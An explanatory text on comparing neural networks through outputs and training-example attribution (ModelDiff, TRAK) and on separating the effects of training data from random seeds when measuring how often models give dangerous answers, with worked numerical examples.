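### Comparing networks through inputs and outputs

Inputs and outputs mean the same thing in both networks, so comparing them needs no alignment. If two language models use the same tokens, a reviewer can subtract the probabilities they assign to each next token; otherwise, the reviewer can compare the probabilities of whole strings. For example, one model might have a single token for "1989" and give it a probability of 0.2, while another gives 0.5 to "198" and then 0.4 to "9", which multiply to 0.2. A reviewer can compare attention tables in a similar way because their rows and columns stand for tokens, but the tables don't show what information a head copies.

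Changing the inputs makes such comparisons more informative. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) looks for changes that strongly affect the predictions of one group of models but hardly affect those of another. For example, overlaying a faint spider web on images raised classifiers' confidence in the label "spider" by 11 percentage points if they were trained with data augmentation (random cropping and flipping), but by only 1 point if they were trained without it.

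The main weakness of comparing outputs is that it can't reveal a behaviour unless some test input triggers it. It also misses internal differences that don't affect the outputs, such as the order in which the two hand-written networks check x₁ and x₂.

### Comparing networks through their training examples

Shah and colleagues found their candidate changes by comparing which training examples each kind of model relies on. They draw many random subsets of the training set, train a model on each, and record its output for a test image x. A linear regression then estimates how much each training example affects that output:

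output for x ≈ θ_x · s,

where s contains a 1 for every example in the subset and a 0 for every other example. The vector θ_x has one entry per training example. Entry 500 refers to example 500 for any architecture, so the vectors for two kinds of model can be subtracted without matching any neurons. The method works even for decision trees, which have no activations.

To compare the vectors, the researchers scale each to length 1 and subtract from the first the part that points along the second. With three training images, suppose that θ_x is (0.6, 0.8, 0) for one kind of model and (1, 0, 0) for the other. Subtracting the shared part, (0.6, 0, 0), from the first vector leaves (0, 0.8, 0), so the second training image matters only to the first kind of model. The researchers repeat this for every test image, find the directions in which the remainders vary most, and collect the test images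 that best fit each direction. A person then guesses which feature those images share and tests the guess by adding that feature to other images.

One case study compared bird classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers first trained on ImageNet. The two kinds of model share no trained weights. The method led the researchers to suspect that the models trained from scratch used the colour yellow to recognise land birds. Adding a yellow patch raised these models' confidence in the land-bird label by 12 percentage points but lowered it in the ImageNet models. The method found similar differences using only test images on which both kinds of model made the same prediction, so it can detect differences that a comparison of predictions would miss.

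Training so many models takes a lot of compute, although ten times fewer gave similar results. *TRAK* (2023) introduces a way to estimate the influence of training examples with less compute, and reports that this method found similar features when applied to the augmentation study. But the estimates depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared methods based on gradients, internal states and surface similarity, and found little agreement between these types on their full sets of scores. A reviewer should therefore use the same method for both networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) finds that the examples rated most influential are relevant on average but do not always have the property under study. They may share something else that occurs alongside it, so the final test on altered inputs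 is essential.

Comparing training examples works only if both kinds of model learned from the same training set, which rules out most comparisons between companies. It also shows which examples matter, but not where the difference lies inside either network. And because it averages over many training runs, it cannot detect a fault in one particular model. Shah and colleagues chose to average over runs to separate the effects of a training method from those of the seed.

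### Separating the effects of data and seed

The same separation is needed to find out whether a change in training data caused a difference. Suppose that a developer trains three models on dataset P and three on dataset Q, each from its own seed, and measures how often each model gives a dangerous answer:

| | Trained on P | Trained on Q |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 12% | 17% |
| Second run | 15% | 20% |
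| Third run | 18% | 23% |

The averages are 15 and 20 per cent, so Q seems to make models more dangerous by 5 percentage points. But a developer with only one model from each dataset could have found anything from an increase of 11 points (23 against 12) to a decrease of 1 point (17 against 18).

Squared differences make it possible to estimate how much of the gap is due to the seed. The average squared difference between a P model and a Q model is 37. Between two models trained on the same dataset, it is 18, for P as well as Q. About half of the squared difference between models from different datasets would therefore be expected even if the data had not changed. In general, the expected squared difference between datasets is

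(μ_P − μ_Q)² + σ_P² + σ_Q²,

where μ_P and μ_Q are the true averages for each dataset and σ_P² and σ_Q² are the variances between seeds. Two P models have an expected squared difference of 2σ_P², and two Q models 2σ_Q². Subtracting the average of these two leaves (μ_P − μ_Q)². In the example, 37 − 18 = 19, which gives an estimated effect of √19, or about 4.4 points.

Six models are too few to be confident that the effect is real. There are ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, and two of these give a gap of at least 5 points, so a gap this large would appear by chance one time in five if the data made no difference. Even a perfect separation of P models from Q models would appear by chance one time in ten. With five models per dataset, there are 126 divisions, so a perfect separation would be much stronger evidence.

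The same design works for internal comparisons. A researcher could train crosscoders both on pairs of P models and on mixed pairs, whose models were trained on different datasets, and attribute to the data only the differences that are larger or more common in the mixed pairs. Errors in the crosscoder would affect both kinds of pair, so much of their effect should cancel out. Six models form 15 pairs. Each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders took about a day to train on one high-end processor, so 15 would take around 15 processor-days for models of that size, far less than training the models.

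### Borrowing a baseline

Public collections of models can supply part of the baseline. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models repeatedly with different seeds. McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m, for example, and the 36 pairs they form show how much such models differ without any change in data. A researcher who trained one more model on altered data could check whether it differs from these nine more than they differ from each other.

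A single new model is limited evidence, however. Even if the altered data had no effect, the new model would have the highest value of the ten on any given measure one time in ten. Van der Wal and colleagues also found a few outlying runs, and the new model could be another outlier. The baseline applies only to models of the same size and training recipe, and it must use the same test as the new comparison. Yang and Park's models had almost equal losses in pretraining but differed widely after fine-tuning, so a baseline measured on the training loss would have greatly underestimated the effect of the seed.

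### Starting both runs from the same weights

Using the same initial weights for both datasets can reduce the noise. If the two models in each row of the table had started from the same weights, Q would be 5 points higher in every row, and the variation between seeds would disappear from the comparison. This works only if an initialisation has similar effects on both datasets. If the pairs had been 12 and 23, 15 and 17, and 18 and 20, the differences would be 11, 2 and 2, and pairing would have helped little. Several initialisations are still necessary, because a result from one might not hold for others.

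However, sharing initial weights does little to keep neurons comparable unless the networks also share some early training. A developer could train one model for a while, then continue training one copy on P and another on Q. This would preserve more of the correspondence between neurons, but the comparison would measure only the effect of the data used after the split. Networks with different architectures usually cannot share initial weights.

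Comparing averages also misses data that make models less predictable. Models trained on P and Q would have the same average if every P model gave dangerous answers 15 per cent of the time, while half of the Q models did so 5 per cent of the time and the other half 25 per cent. But Q would be a much riskier choice for a developer who can train only one model. A seed baseline also can't show that an individual model is safe. If a dangerous behaviour arose from an unlucky seed, the comparison would correctly attribute it to chance, but the model would be just as dangerous.
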